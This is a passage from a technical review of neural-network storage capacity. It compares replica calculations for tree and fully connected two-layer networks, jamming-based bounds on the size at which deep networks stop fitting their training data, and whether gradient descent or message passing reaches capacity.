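The replica-symmetric calculation overestimates the capacity by 11 per cent for ReLU and by 2 to 3 per cent for the three smooth activations. One step of replica symmetry breaking reduces the error to about 0.5 per cent for ReLU and less than 0.1 per cent for the others. A ReLU network with 10,000 weights can store about 26,500 random patterns, compared with 20,000 for a perceptron of the same size.

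Two earlier figures for ReLU need correcting. Baldassi and colleagues first published a one-step capacity of 2.92 because their numerical solver had converged to the replica-symmetric solution. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan obtained 2.664 and showed that the one-step value could not exceed 2.85, and Baldassi and colleagues then revised their figure to match. The 2019 paper also gives a load of 0.615 for the first instability, but solving the stability equation numerically gives about 1.72, which agrees with the table.

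Near capacity, the largest overlap in the ReLU and erf networks approaches 1 in the same way as in the perceptron at negative margins. Annesi and colleagues fitted the distance from 1 as a power of α_c − α and found an exponent of about 1.4157, which matches the jamming theory of the perceptron. A wide tree network therefore seems to run out of solutions as this perceptron does, although the network's capacity depends on its activation.

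### Positive margins

Less is known about two-layer networks at nonzero margins, because Annesi and colleagues computed exact capacities only at κ = 0. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived a one-step formula for any margin, which must be minimised numerically over two parameters, and plotted the results for ReLU, erf and x². For ReLU, Annesi and colleagues also mapped how the margin affects the loads at which replica symmetry and one-step breaking fail. The value of 0.90 for ReLU at κ = 0.5 is therefore an upper estimate.

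We can use the stability condition of Annesi and colleagues to check whether the rescaled formula could be exact at some larger margin. When q tends to 1, the condition becomes

E[φ″(z)²]/E[φ′(z)²] + α_c(κ) Φ(κ/σ) < 1,

where α_c(κ) is the replica-symmetric capacity. The second term is the number of active patterns per weight and shrinks as the margin grows. The first term measures how sharply the activation bends. For the perceptron it is zero, which leaves the condition from the negative-margin case.

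For ReLU, the slope jumps at zero, so the first term is infinite and replica symmetry fails before capacity at every margin. For x², the first term is exactly 1, with the same consequence. For erf, it is 0.8, and the total drops below 1 once the margin exceeds about 1.5. Beyond that margin, the overlaps do not start to split gradually before capacity, although this condition cannot rule out an abrupt transition. Rescaling the perceptron's curve therefore gives an approximation, which could be exact only for smooth activations at large margins.

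### Limits of the model

The central limit theorem applies to the output f only if there are many hidden units, and the fields are Gaussian only if each unit has many inputs. With a few hidden units, f can be far from Gaussian. With four ReLUs, for example, all four fields are negative for one random input in 16, and f is then exactly zero. Stojnic's *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) obtains an upper bound of 3.11 patterns per weight for this network. That is higher than the wide network's 2.93 at a comparable level of approximation, but an upper bound doesn't establish that narrow networks store more.

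Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan expect the results to also hold when the number of inputs and the number of hidden units grow together, as long as each unit still receives many inputs. Fixing the output weights is a milder restriction, because the capacity formula is the same for any fixed output weights whose squares add up to K, provided that a few of them don't dominate the sum. Training them would add only K parameters, few compared with N.

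If the adjustable weights are restricted to +1 and −1, a network cannot store more than one pattern per weight, so the capacity of threshold units is no longer unlimited. For wide networks with such weights, Baldassi and colleagues calculate capacities of 0.947 patterns per weight for threshold units and 0.904 for ReLU, compared with 0.833 for the binary perceptron.

The separate groups of inputs are the largest departure from networks in practical use, where every hidden unit usually reads the whole input.

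### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected two-layer network, each of the K hidden units has N weights, one per input, so the load is P/(NK). *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) calculates the capacity of this network for general activations, again with fixed output weights and random patterns. Because the hidden units now share their inputs, their weight vectors can be correlated, and the calculation needs extra overlaps to describe these correlations.

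They found that, at every load and margin, the weight vectors of different hidden units, each multiplied by its output weight, have an overlap of −1/(K−1). This is the most negative overlap that every pair among K vectors can share, and it makes the vectors sum to zero. The linear parts of the hidden units therefore cancel. Otherwise they would add up to a single perceptron with only N weights, which could contribute little to storing a number of patterns proportional to NK. Physicists call this arrangement a *division of labour*, and had already found negative correlations in fully connected networks of threshold units.

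The replica-symmetric capacity is once more a rescaled perceptron curve. The mean slope E[φ′(z)] is the size of the linear part, and its square drops out of both averages:

α_c(κ) = [(E[φ′(z)²] − E[φ′(z)]²)/τ²] × α_G(κ/τ), with τ² = σ² − E[φ′(z)]².

Removing the linear part raises both the average degree of the activation and the capacity at κ = 0. For ReLU, the average degree rises from 1.47 to 2.75. The function x² has no linear part, so its capacity is the same in both architectures.

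| Activation | Tree, replica-symmetric | Tree, one-step | Fully connected, replica-symmetric | Fully connected, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| x² | 4 | 3.375 | 4 | 3.375 |

The replica-symmetric formula is much less reliable here. It exceeds the one-step value by 44 per cent for ReLU and by 73 per cent for erf, and its values put the activations in a different order from the tree network's. Further steps of symmetry breaking could give capacities below the one-step values. Nishiyama and Ohzeki also plotted one-step capacities at positive margins and found the largest differences from replica symmetry at small margins. At κ = 0.5, the rescaled formula gives about 0.74 for ReLU, below the tree network's 0.90, because cancelling the linear parts also makes the output smaller.

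One cause of the symmetry breaking is specific to fully connected networks. Swapping two hidden units with the same output weight does not change what the network computes, so every solution has very many equivalent copies. At low loads, a solution and its copies belong to one connected region, and a hidden unit in one solution resembles none of the hidden units in another. Above a certain load, the region splits and the copies lie in separate clusters. A hidden unit then resembles a particular hidden unit in another solution from the same cluster.

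Nishiyama and Ohzeki place this transition at a load of 0.897 for ReLU, less than a quarter of the one-step capacity, and at 0.785 for x². In both cases the overlap between solutions grows continuously from zero, and replica symmetry fails at the same load. For erf, the solutions stay connected up to a load of 4.142, just below the one-step capacity of 4.186, and the overlap then jumps from zero to about 0.59.

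Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained networks with 10,000 weights to look for solutions that would contradict these figures. Training succeeded only up to loads of about 2.5 for ReLU and 3.8 for erf, so they found none. The measured overlap between hidden units approached −1/(K−1) as the load increased, as the theory predicts.

These capacities apply only when the number of hidden units is small compared with the number of inputs. For example, a fully connected network with the activation x² computes a quadratic function of its inputs, which has N(N+1)/2 coefficients however many hidden units there are. By Cover's count, it can therefore fit at most about N² random patterns. When K equals N, that is one pattern per weight, far below the value of 3.375 in the table.

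Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, give a guarantee that does not require narrow networks. A network with d inputs and m hidden units has md + 2m trainable parameters, including the output weights and a bias for each hidden unit. For almost all activations used in practice, it can memorise at least md/2 (rounded down) data points in general position. With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is 50,000 points for 100,200 parameters.

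Madden and Thrampoulidis show that their figure is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible for this kind of guarantee. It is much lower than the 3.8 patterns per weight that the one-step calculation gives for ReLU, but it covers general data instead of typical random labels, and its proof uses linear algebra instead of the replica method. The guarantee also requires the activation to be sufficiently nonlinear. For the activation x² with 100 inputs, it covers at most 5,050 points, the number of coefficients in a quadratic form in 100 variables.

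## At what size does a deep network stop fitting its training data?

Deep networks have no counterpart to Gardner's formula. Experimenters can instead measure N*, the smallest number of parameters with which a given training procedure fits P patterns. Geiger and colleagues measured it for fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. With random labels, training stopped fitting the data at about 2.8 to 2.9 patterns per parameter, whether the network had two hidden layers or five. They also adapted an argument about particle packings to show why N* should be at most a fixed multiple of P. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller derivation and more details of the experiments. Physicists still compare networks to packings, as Li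 and Goldenfeld do in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026).

### Why a bad minimum needs many unsatisfied patterns

Gradient descent can get stuck at a *bad minimum*, a point where some patterns are still unsatisfied but every small step raises the loss. Geiger and colleagues argue that a certain number of unsatisfied patterns is needed to hold the parameters at such a point. When a network has many more parameters than patterns, there are too few patterns to do this.

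The loss is again the quadratic hinge loss, ½ Σ r² over the unsatisfied patterns. The gap is r = y f(x) − ε, where f(x) is the network's output and ε = ½. Suppose we move the parameters along a straight line, and write r′ and r″ for the first and second derivatives of a pattern's gap along that line. The curvature of the loss is then

Σ (r′)² + Σ r r″,

with both sums over the unsatisfied patterns. The *Hessian* is the matrix that contains the curvature in every direction. The formula splits it into a slope part, Σ (r′)², and a bending part, Σ r r″.

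The slope part is never negative, and it is zero in any direction that leaves the gaps of all unsatisfied patterns unchanged to first order. Each unsatisfied pattern removes at most one dimension from the space of such directions, so with U unsatisfied patterns at least N − U dimensions remain. The bending part can have either sign. Let C₀ be the fraction of its N eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) that are negative.

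If C₀N is larger than U, the two sets of directions have to overlap, just as two planes through the same point in ordinary space share a line. Take 1,000 parameters, 300 unsatisfied patterns and C₀ = ½. The slope part vanishes in at least 700 dimensions and the bending part is negative in 500, so they have at least 200 dimensions in common. In those dimensions the loss curves downwards, and the point is not a minimum. A bad minimum therefore requires U ≥ C₀N. Since U cannot exceed P, no bad minimum exists once N is above P/C₀, which gives

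N* ≤ P/C₀.

For ReLU networks C₀ is about ½, but the bound is weaker than N* ≤ 2P because a ReLU has a kink where its input is zero. If a unit's input is exactly zero for some pattern, the loss can have a V-shaped valley there, which holds the parameters in place without curvature. Geiger and colleagues counted these zero inputs in networks trained close to the threshold and found 0.25 per parameter with two hidden layers, 0.21 with five, and 0.19 when the data were images. Subtracting the largest figure from ½ gives U ≥ N/4, and so N* ≤ 4P.

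U also has an upper limit. If the loss falls to zero as the network grows towards N*, the gaps of the unsatisfied patterns all approach zero. Setting these gaps to zero gives U equations in N unknowns, which generally have a solution only if U is at most N.

The same count reproduces the known results for the perceptron. Its weights move on a sphere, and along a great circle a signed output h has second derivative −h. Near the threshold, the unsatisfied patterns have outputs close to the margin κ, so each contributes about κ times its shortfall to the bending part. If the margin is negative, the bending part is negative in every direction, so C₀ is 1 and the perceptron must have as many active patterns as weights. If the margin is positive, the bending part is positive in every direction, so C₀ is 0 and only the upper limit remains. Deep ReLU networks lie between these two cases.

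### What the argument assumes

N has to be the number of parameters that affect the output. If the biases in one layer are so negative that none of its ReLUs ever responds, the output is constant, and training is stuck at a bad minimum however large the network is. Linear activations also reduce the effective number of parameters, because the whole network then computes a linear function, which has only one more free coefficient than it has inputs. Geiger and colleagues checked for such losses by calculating how many independent ways the parameters could change the output near the training inputs. With a sensible initialisation, this number fell short of N by only one per hidden unit, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. In a network with three hidden layers of 51 units, this removes 153 of about 8,000 parameters.

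The argument for C₀ = ½ in ReLU networks is not a proof. Away from the kinks, the network's output is linear in each individual weight, so the diagonal entries of the bending part are zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. This guarantees some negative eigenvalues, but a few large negative ones could balance many small positive ones.

Geiger and colleagues used a symmetry of random labels to argue that the bending part has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. Reversing all the labels and all the output weights leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes the sign of any product of an odd number of the output's Hessians (apart from terms that contribute nothing to the trace). The average trace of every odd power of the bending part is therefore zero, as it must be for a symmetric spectrum. They assume that one large network behaves like the average. They also average the shortfalls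 separately from the second derivatives, a step they call "more tricky", although both depend on the same weights and data.

The measured spectra look symmetric for ReLU networks, both with random labels and with images. For tanh networks, which have no kinks, C₀ was about 0.43, which gives N* ≤ 2.3P. Spigler and colleagues conjecture that C₀ stays above zero for large networks of any ordinary architecture.

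The derivation also assumes that the bending part has few zero eigenvalues. This fails for a single hidden layer with many inputs. If each ReLU has d inputs, the only nonzero second derivatives link a unit's output weight with its own input weights and bias. Each unit then contributes one negative eigenvalue, one positive eigenvalue and d zeros. With ten inputs, C₀ is about 1/12, and nothing remains of the bound after subtracting the kinks' contribution. The assumption can also fail when a data set contains the same input with opposite labels. No network can fit both copies, and their contributions to the bending part can cancel.

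Finally, the argument concerns only where training can come to rest. It puts no limit on how long training takes to reach zero loss.

### Random labels

To locate N*, Geiger and colleagues placed inputs at random on a sphere and gave each one of two labels with equal probability. For each P, they started with a network wide enough to fit every pattern and reduced its width, keeping the depth fixed, until training failed. With the hinge loss, they trained each network on all the patterns at every step for two million steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They varied P from 500 to 60,000 and counted a run as a failure when the number of unsatisfied patterns exceeded a tenth of the number of parameters. With cross-entropy, they used a million steps of stochastic gradient descent.

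In both cases, N* grew in proportion to P and depended little on the depth or the number of inputs. With short training runs, networks of any size failed to fit the larger data sets. Only longer training lowered N* enough for its plot against P to be a straight line.

To examine the threshold more closely, Geiger and colleagues used three networks of about 8,000 parameters, with two, three and five hidden layers of 62, 51 and 40 units respectively. They kept each network's size fixed, varied the number of patterns and trained for up to ten million steps. Below a load of 2.8, training satisfied every pattern. Above 2.9, it left more than 0.7 unsatisfied patterns per parameter. Between these loads, the networks were still changing when training ended, much as physical systems slow down near a critical point.

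Spigler and colleagues report 128 runs of the network with three hidden layers, at loads between 2.8 and 3.3. In 37 runs every pattern was satisfied, and in 74 more than 0.4 patterns per parameter remained unsatisfied. Most of the other runs ended with one to four unsatisfied patterns, which the researchers attribute to rounding errors. Almost no runs ended with an intermediate number of unsatisfied patterns, so the transition is abrupt.

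At the threshold, U jumps from 0 to about 0.75 per parameter. About a quarter of all patterns then fall short of the margin, but few are misclassified, because the output still has the correct sign when the shortfall is below ½. The number of misclassified patterns grows smoothly from zero as the loss increases.

These results are consistent with the bound, which guarantees a fit only up to a load of 0.25, but the networks reached about eleven times that load. A factor of about four arises because the derivation allows for all P patterns to be unsatisfied, when only a quarter are. The remaining factor of three arises because the networks had 0.75 unsatisfied patterns per parameter, while the bound requires only 0.25. The argument therefore explains why N* grows at most in proportion to P, but it does not predict the constant.

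The measured load of 2.8 to 2.9 is higher than the perceptron's capacity of 2 and close to the capacity of 2.65 for a wide tree network with ReLUs. It is below the one-step estimate of 3.8 for a fully connected two-layer ReLU network, though training fitted that network only up to a load of about 2.5. These comparisons are rough because N* also depends on the training procedure. Geiger and colleagues noticed that the threshold shifts mildly with the optimiser, the batch size and the learning rate. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) concludes that counting parameters alone is not a useful guide to how many samples a network can fit. In its experiments, nearly every part of the training routine affected that number, as did the activation function and the data. The measured load therefore applies to fully connected ReLU networks trained with this procedure.

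### Handwritten digits

Real data can be much easier to fit. Geiger and colleagues trained networks to separate even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They replaced the 784 pixels of each image with its components along the ten directions in which the images vary most. The networks had to be narrow enough to compute the Hessian, so with all the pixels, most of the weights would have been in the first layer.

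A network with five hidden layers of 30 units, or about 3,900 parameters, again had an abrupt transition. U jumped to about 0.5 per parameter instead of 0.75, so the value it jumps to depends on the data. Spigler and colleagues found the jump while varying P between 31,000 and 68,000, or loads of about 8 to 17. The network therefore fitted at least three times as many digits as random patterns. Depth again had little effect on N* in networks with one, three and five hidden layers.

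N* also grew more slowly than P, and Geiger and colleagues could not tell whether N* would keep growing for larger data sets or level off.

In a linear model, a rule behind the labels can greatly raise the threshold. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), a fraction of the labels is random and the rest follow a fixed rule. When all labels are random, the threshold with the hinge loss is Cover's value of 2. It rises as the random fraction shrinks, and for small fractions it grows as the inverse cube root of that fraction. For a linear rule, the threshold is 3.8 patterns per weight with 10 per cent random labels, 8.5 with 1 per cent and 18.6 with 0.1 per cent. Even a small share of random labels therefore keeps the threshold finite, and N* still grows in proportion to P.

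N* could level off as the training set grows if the classes are cleanly separated. In *Memorization With Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024) cover each class with balls, which must be small near the boundary between the classes but can be large elsewhere. Their algorithm then constructs a network with two hidden layers that fits the data with high probability. The required network size depends on the number of balls, their extent and the distance between the classes, but not directly on the number of samples. If new samples fall inside the existing balls, a network of the same size is enough. With random labels, nearly every sample may need its own ball, in which case the required size grows with the number of samples.

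The description that suits MNIST data reduced to ten components depends on how many even and odd digits the reduction makes hard to tell apart. The experiments did not measure this.

### Fewer active patterns than parameters

At the threshold, U is below one per parameter, so deep networks are hypostatic. For the perceptron and the deep networks, the counts are:

| Network | Directions with negative bending part | U/N allowed | U/N at the threshold |
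|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, κ < 0 | all | 1 | 1 |
| Perceptron, κ = 0.5 | none | 0 to 1 | 0.66 |
| Deep ReLU, random labels | half | 0.25 to 1 | about 0.75 |
| Deep ReLU, MNIST | half | 0.31 to 1 | about 0.5 |

Packings of ellipses are also hypostatic. An ellipse can rotate as well as move, and unlike for spheres, the bending part of its energy is not negative in every direction. Geiger and colleagues therefore place deep networks in the same class as ellipses.

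The measured Hessians support this classification. Close to the threshold, the slope part has N − U zero eigenvalues, about a quarter of all directions for random labels and half for MNIST. Its other eigenvalues form a continuous range separated from zero by a gap, as theory predicts for hypostatic packings. The eigenvalues of the bending part shrink in proportion to the square root of the loss. Near the threshold, the loss therefore curves strongly in some directions and is almost flat in many others.

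The distribution of gaps does not fit the comparison as well. Geiger and colleagues found power laws for small shortfalls (exponent θ) and small positive gaps (exponent γ). Both held over about a factor of 100, with the same exponents for all three depths of ReLU network:

| System | θ | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres, and the perceptron with κ < 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Deep ReLU, random labels | 0.3 | 0.2 |
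| Deep tanh, random labels | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Deep ReLU, MNIST | too variable | 0.25 |

Theory predicts no such power laws for ellipses. Brito, Ikeda and colleagues (2018), in *Universality of jamming of non-spherical particles*, showed that ellipsoids behave like "breathing" spheres, whose size can change. They then solved a generalised perceptron with hypostatic jamming and found no power laws in its forces or gaps. *Mean field theory of jamming of nonspherical particles* (2019) also uses a perceptron of this kind. One parameter of the model represents how far the particles deviate from spheres, and setting it to zero restores the ordinary perceptron (*Statistical physics of complex systems*).

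The other solved hypostatic models do not have power laws either. The perceptron at positive margins has a smooth distribution of gaps, and Franz, Hwang and Urbani note that critical power laws had appeared only in models that were both isostatic and marginally stable. Deep networks are hypostatic, like packings of ellipses, but they do have power laws. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that no theory explains the exponents of these power laws.

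The exponents also do not satisfy the relation that holds for spheres, which for θ = 0.3 requires γ to be at least 0.43, about twice the measured value. That relation applies to isostatic states, where opening one contact leaves only one way to move, so the mismatch is not a contradiction. Geiger and colleagues take the power laws as a hint that training near the threshold proceeds by avalanches, in which many patterns become satisfied or unsatisfied at once, but they had not yet observed such avalanches directly.

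### Why the margin only sets a scale

Training does not limit the size of the weights, so the value of ε does not affect the threshold. Multiplying ε, the output weights and the output bias by ten makes every gap ten times larger and the loss a hundred times larger, but the same patterns remain satisfied. The network therefore has no counterpart to the perceptron's curve α_c(κ) unless we fix the size of the weights.

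The relevant margin is the output relative to the size of the weights, and it becomes small near the threshold. A perceptron whose weights can have any length shows this effect. At load 1.5, its largest margin at the standard length is about 0.19, so the weights must be at least 2.7 times that length to give every pattern an output of ½. At load 1.9 they must be about 15 times the standard length, and the required length grows without limit as the load approaches 2. Spigler and colleagues link a similar divergence in deep networks to the peak in test error.

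Free weight lengths also restrict the form of a bad minimum. At a minimum, a slight rescaling of the output weights and bias cannot lower the loss. For the quadratic hinge loss, this requires

Σ r² = ε Σ |r|,

summed over the unsatisfied patterns. If every shortfall were smaller than ε, the left side would be smaller than the right, so at least one pattern must have the wrong sign or an output of zero. The shortfalls cannot all become small together at a true minimum. A perceptron with free weight length shows the consequence clearly. At load 2, its lowest loss jumps from zero to ε²/π per weight, instead of rising smoothly as it does when the length is fixed.

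Therefore, when a deep network finishes training with a very small positive loss, either a few misclassified patterns must balance many slight shortfalls, or the network's outputs must still have been growing when training stopped. This weakens the derivation of the upper limit U ≤ N, which assumes that all shortfalls vanish together. The lower limit is unaffected because it applies to a minimum at any loss.

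To obtain a curve like the perceptron's, one would have to fix the weight lengths in every layer and measure N* at several margins. Nobody appears to have done this for deep networks. The closest result is a theorem for two-layer networks with random labels by Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. Suppose m hidden units read d inputs, the weight vector of each unit has length at most B, and the root-mean-square output weight is also at most B. If the network reaches margin δ on a fraction of the patterns clearly above one half, then

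P ≤ constant × md × log(Bd/δ).

The theorem shows that reducing the margin δ tenfold raises the limit only by a fixed amount per parameter, but it does not specify the constant, so it gives no capacity curve. As δ tends to zero, the limit disappears. Montanari and Zhong explain that this effect is real, since a network with a saw-shaped activation can classify far more patterns than it has parameters if the margin can be arbitrarily small.

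### What could explain the different exponents?

The small two-layer networks studied by Franz, Hwang and Urbani had the same exponents as jammed spheres whenever they were isostatic. Their paper and Geiger and colleagues' paper appeared at the same time in 2018, and each mentions the other's result as a puzzle for future work. The networks in the two papers differ in several ways, and only some of these differences have been tested.

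Kinks in the activation function do not by themselves explain why networks are hypostatic or have unusual exponents. Tanh networks show both properties without any kinks, while the small ReLU machines are isostatic and have the same exponents as spheres despite their kinks. In deep networks, however, ReLU and tanh do give different exponents.

Incomplete training also probably does not explain the low number of active patterns, at least in tanh networks. Geiger and colleagues trained a tanh network with 2,232 parameters on 11,000 random patterns. Its Hessian had only 11 negative eigenvalues after ten million steps and 6 after a hundred million, all tiny, so the network was close to a true minimum. The evidence is weaker for ReLU networks, where about 10 per cent of the eigenvalues were still negative at the end. Kinks may stabilise those directions, or training may not have finished.

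Another possible explanation is that the measurements cover too narrow a range. The power laws in deep networks cover a factor of about 100. In the soft committee and ReLU machines, Franz, Hwang and Urbani found that the gaps followed a different power law from that of spheres over a factor of about 1,000, and that the exponent of spheres appeared only at smaller gaps. Larger deep networks, or runs closer to the threshold, might also have different exponents.

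Trained output weights could plausibly explain the low number of active patterns. In a small ReLU machine, training adjusts only one layer, and the output is piecewise linear in that layer's weights. Apart from kinks, all the curvature comes from the fixed length of the weight vectors. In a deep network, training adjusts several layers, and the output contains products of weights from different layers. The simplest product, uv, curves upwards along u = v and downwards along u = −v. Such products give the curvature both signs, which makes a hypostatic minimum possible, but they do not explain the power laws.

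Neither group tested this by freezing a deep network's output layer or by fixing its weight lengths to see whether the exponents change. The hidden units also receive separate inputs in the small machines but shared inputs in the deep networks. Franz, Hwang and Urbani suggest comparing deep networks with two hypostatic cases, the perceptron at positive margins and the soft committee machine at low loads. This comparison might help explain the number of active patterns, but the lack of power laws in the perceptron's gaps suggests that it cannot explain the exponents.

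### Guarantees for any labels

The experiments measure typical behaviour on random labels. Memorisation theorems instead give a network size at which, for every possible labelling, there are weights that fit the data. In 1988 Eric Baum showed that one hidden layer of m threshold units with d inputs can memorise about md points in general position, by assigning each unit its own batch of d points. He asked whether the number of points that deeper networks can memorise also grows in proportion to their number of connections.

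*Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* (Vershynin, 2020) comes close to a positive answer. It considers P points of length one that are separated by a minimum distance. If the network has at least a constant times P log⁵P connections, not counting those into the first two layers of units, then for any labels there are weights that reproduce them. The result holds at any depth, provided no layer is extremely narrow.

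The proof constructs these weights in two stages. In random layers with high thresholds, only a small share of the units respond to each point, so different points produce almost perpendicular patterns of activity. A simple unit can then assign the correct labels to one batch of points, and a later layer combines the batches. Threshold units require some minimum distance between points, because a layer of them can map the points of a line to only a limited number of different outputs and would merge points that are too close together.

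Vershynin's theorem describes how the required size grows but does not estimate N* at practical sizes. For 10,000 patterns, log⁵P is about 66,000, so with all constants set to one, the theorem would require about 66,000 connections per pattern.

Other constructions need far fewer parameters than patterns. Dirksen and colleagues describe a result by Gal Vardi and others showing that a ReLU network of constant width can fit P separated points in a fixed number of dimensions with about √P parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible growth. At constant width, the depth must also grow roughly as √P. Since P random labels contain P bits, each parameter must store about √P bits, which requires very precise weights.

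The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers is at most of order N log N, so N* must grow almost in proportion to P if the network has to fit every labelling. The proportionality seen with random labels is therefore unsurprising for networks with two to five hidden layers. This bound does not determine whether such networks could fit more than 2.9 random patterns per parameter if training found better weights.

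### The threshold under lazy training

Montanari and Zhong derived a threshold for networks that gradient descent can provably train. They studied *lazy training*, in which the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. With m hidden units and d inputs, this approximation has md adjustable parameters, so fitting P arbitrary outputs exactly requires md ≥ P. For random inputs, they proved that an exact fit exists with high probability once md exceeds P by a factor that is a power of log(md). In simulations with 20 inputs, the training error dropped sharply to zero when the number of parameters reached the number of patterns, so the logarithmic factor is probably unnecessary.

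Montanari and Zhong also connected this result to ordinary two-layer networks with a smooth activation. The hidden units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero, and a large constant multiplies the output. Gradient descent with very small steps then reduces the training error to zero exponentially fast under nearly the same condition on md. With the usual scaling of the output, the guarantee requires md to be much larger than P². They expect a better proof to remove this requirement.

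The lazy threshold is for fitting exact outputs, whereas the hinge loss only requires outputs beyond the margin. A linear approximation with N parameters combines N fixed functions of the input, and by Cover's count, for large N no such combination can meet even this weaker requirement for more than about 2N patterns with random labels. The networks of Geiger and colleagues fitted up to 2.8 patterns per parameter, so at that ratio they must have moved beyond the linear approximation around their starting weights.

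## Does training find a solution whenever one exists?

Gradient descent can reach the perceptron's capacity when the margin is zero or positive, but with a negative margin or a nonlinear hidden layer it fails at a load below capacity. At κ = −0.5 it falls short by less than 5 per cent of capacity, and theory suggests that a different algorithm can reach capacity. It is not known whether any fast algorithm can do so at more negative margins.

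### Why a convex problem is easy

If κ is zero or above and a solution v exists, the quadratic hinge loss has no bad minima when the weight vector can move anywhere inside the ball of radius √N instead of only on its surface. Along the straight line to v from any vector w that violates some patterns, every output changes linearly. The loss is a convex function of the outputs, so a fraction t of the way along the line it is at most (1 − t) times its value at w. Every such w therefore has a downhill path to a solution. If gradient descent ends at a solution shorter than √N, we can stretch it to full length, as in Stojnic's proof.

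If κ is negative, the problem is trivial inside the ball, because the zero vector gives every pattern an output of 0, which is above κ. Reaching the surface of the ball is hard, because the weight vector can get stuck in a corner between several constraints on the way. In a two-layer network, the problem is non-convex at every margin.

Even if bad minima exist, training may never end in one. To find out how close training gets to capacity, we have to run it and compare the result with an accurate value of the capacity.

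### Gradient descent against the exact capacity

In 2023, when only approximate capacities were available, Baldassi and colleagues tested two algorithms on perceptrons with 1,000 weights and negative margins. The algorithms reached loads close to a capacity estimate based on one step of replica symmetry breaking. Further steps could only lower that estimate, so the researchers concluded that efficient algorithms could probably reach capacity. Two years later, Annesi and colleagues calculated the exact capacities and found that gradient descent still fell short of them.

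They trained with a form of cross-entropy in which a pattern with gap r adds ln(1 + e^(−γr))/γ to the loss, where γ is a constant. Each run stopped when every pattern met the margin, or after two million steps for the perceptron and 100,000 for the two-layer network. The two-layer network was a tree committee machine with 100 ReLU hidden units.

| Network | Weights N | Loads plotted | Exact capacity |
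|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, κ = −0.5 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 4.5 to 4.75 | 4.70 |
| Perceptron, κ = −1.5 | 100 to 400 | 28 to 36 | about 36.5 |
| ReLU tree, κ = 0 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 2.65 |

In all three cases, the success rate dropped at loads within the plotted range and below the exact capacity, and the drop became steeper as N grew. The plotted ranges therefore imply that gradient descent reaches at least 95 per cent of capacity at κ = −0.5, at least about 77 per cent at κ = −1.5, and at least about 60 per cent for the ReLU tree. At κ = −1.5, it succeeds at much higher loads than the simple convex algorithm of Montanari and colleagues, which stops at load 15.

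The results also depended on when the weights were rescaled to their fixed length. The perceptron did best when the length of its weights could vary during training and was reset only for counting errors. This rescaling does little harm because it multiplies all the perceptron's outputs by the same factor. In a two-layer network, rescaling each hidden unit's weights separately changes what the network computes, and the tree network did better when its weights were rescaled after every step.

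The evidence for a true threshold below capacity is weakest at κ = −0.5, where the gap is small. In replies to the journal's referees, Annesi and colleagues called the number of training steps critical and said that a smaller learning rate could help but would take much more computation. They ran 10 to 100 trials for each network size and placed the threshold roughly where the curves for the largest networks cross one half. Since training slows near its threshold, longer runs might close part of the gap.

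### Message passing from cluster to cluster

A version of *approximate message passing* is also guaranteed to reach capacity under certain conditions. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the table of patterns or its transpose, applies a simple function to each entry, and subtracts a correction for the influence of earlier steps. Andrea Montanari developed an *incremental* version for a model of disordered magnets. It adds up many small steps, each almost perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones, so the vector keeps getting longer.

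*Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (El Alaoui and Sellke, 2020) adapted this method to negative margins. If replica symmetry breaking is full, the solutions form clusters within clusters. The average of many solutions with mutual overlap q has squared length qN, so the centre of a large, loose cluster lies deep inside the sphere, and the centres of the smaller clusters within it lie farther out. The algorithm moves outwards through this hierarchy, and El Alaoui and Sellke expect it to end near the centre of one of the smallest clusters. Near capacity, the largest overlap approaches 1, so this centre lies almost on the sphere. Rescaling it to the sphere gives weights that meet the margin up to a vanishing error.

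The guarantee requires the overlaps between typical solutions to fill a continuous range, because small steps cannot follow the hierarchy across a gap. To find the load at which a gap first appears, Annesi and colleagues fixed the margin and raised the load until the calculated slope of the overlap function q(x) became negative. Franz and colleagues had also used a negative slope as the sign of a jump in q(x).

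According to their phase diagram, the overlaps have no gap at κ = −0.5, all the way up to capacity. If this is right, incremental message passing can reach capacity there, and the shortfall is a weakness of gradient descent rather than a property of the problem. The no-gap condition rests on a replica calculation that nobody has proved. Gradient descent also falls short at κ = −1.5, where the overlaps do have a gap near capacity.

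### Gaps among typical solutions and among all solutions

A gap among typical solutions does not prove that a problem is hard, because an algorithm may find an atypical one. David Gamarnik introduced a stronger condition, the *overlap gap property*, which requires that no two solutions, typical or atypical, have an overlap within some interval.

When the stronger property holds, *stable* algorithms fail. These are algorithms whose output changes only slightly when the patterns change slightly. Suppose such an algorithm has solved one problem, and we gradually replace the problem's patterns with new ones. The solution must move gradually from an overlap of 1 with the original solution to a low overlap, so it would have to cross the forbidden interval, which it cannot do. This argument also requires the interval to be empty for overlaps between a solution to the original problem and a solution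 to a partly changed one.

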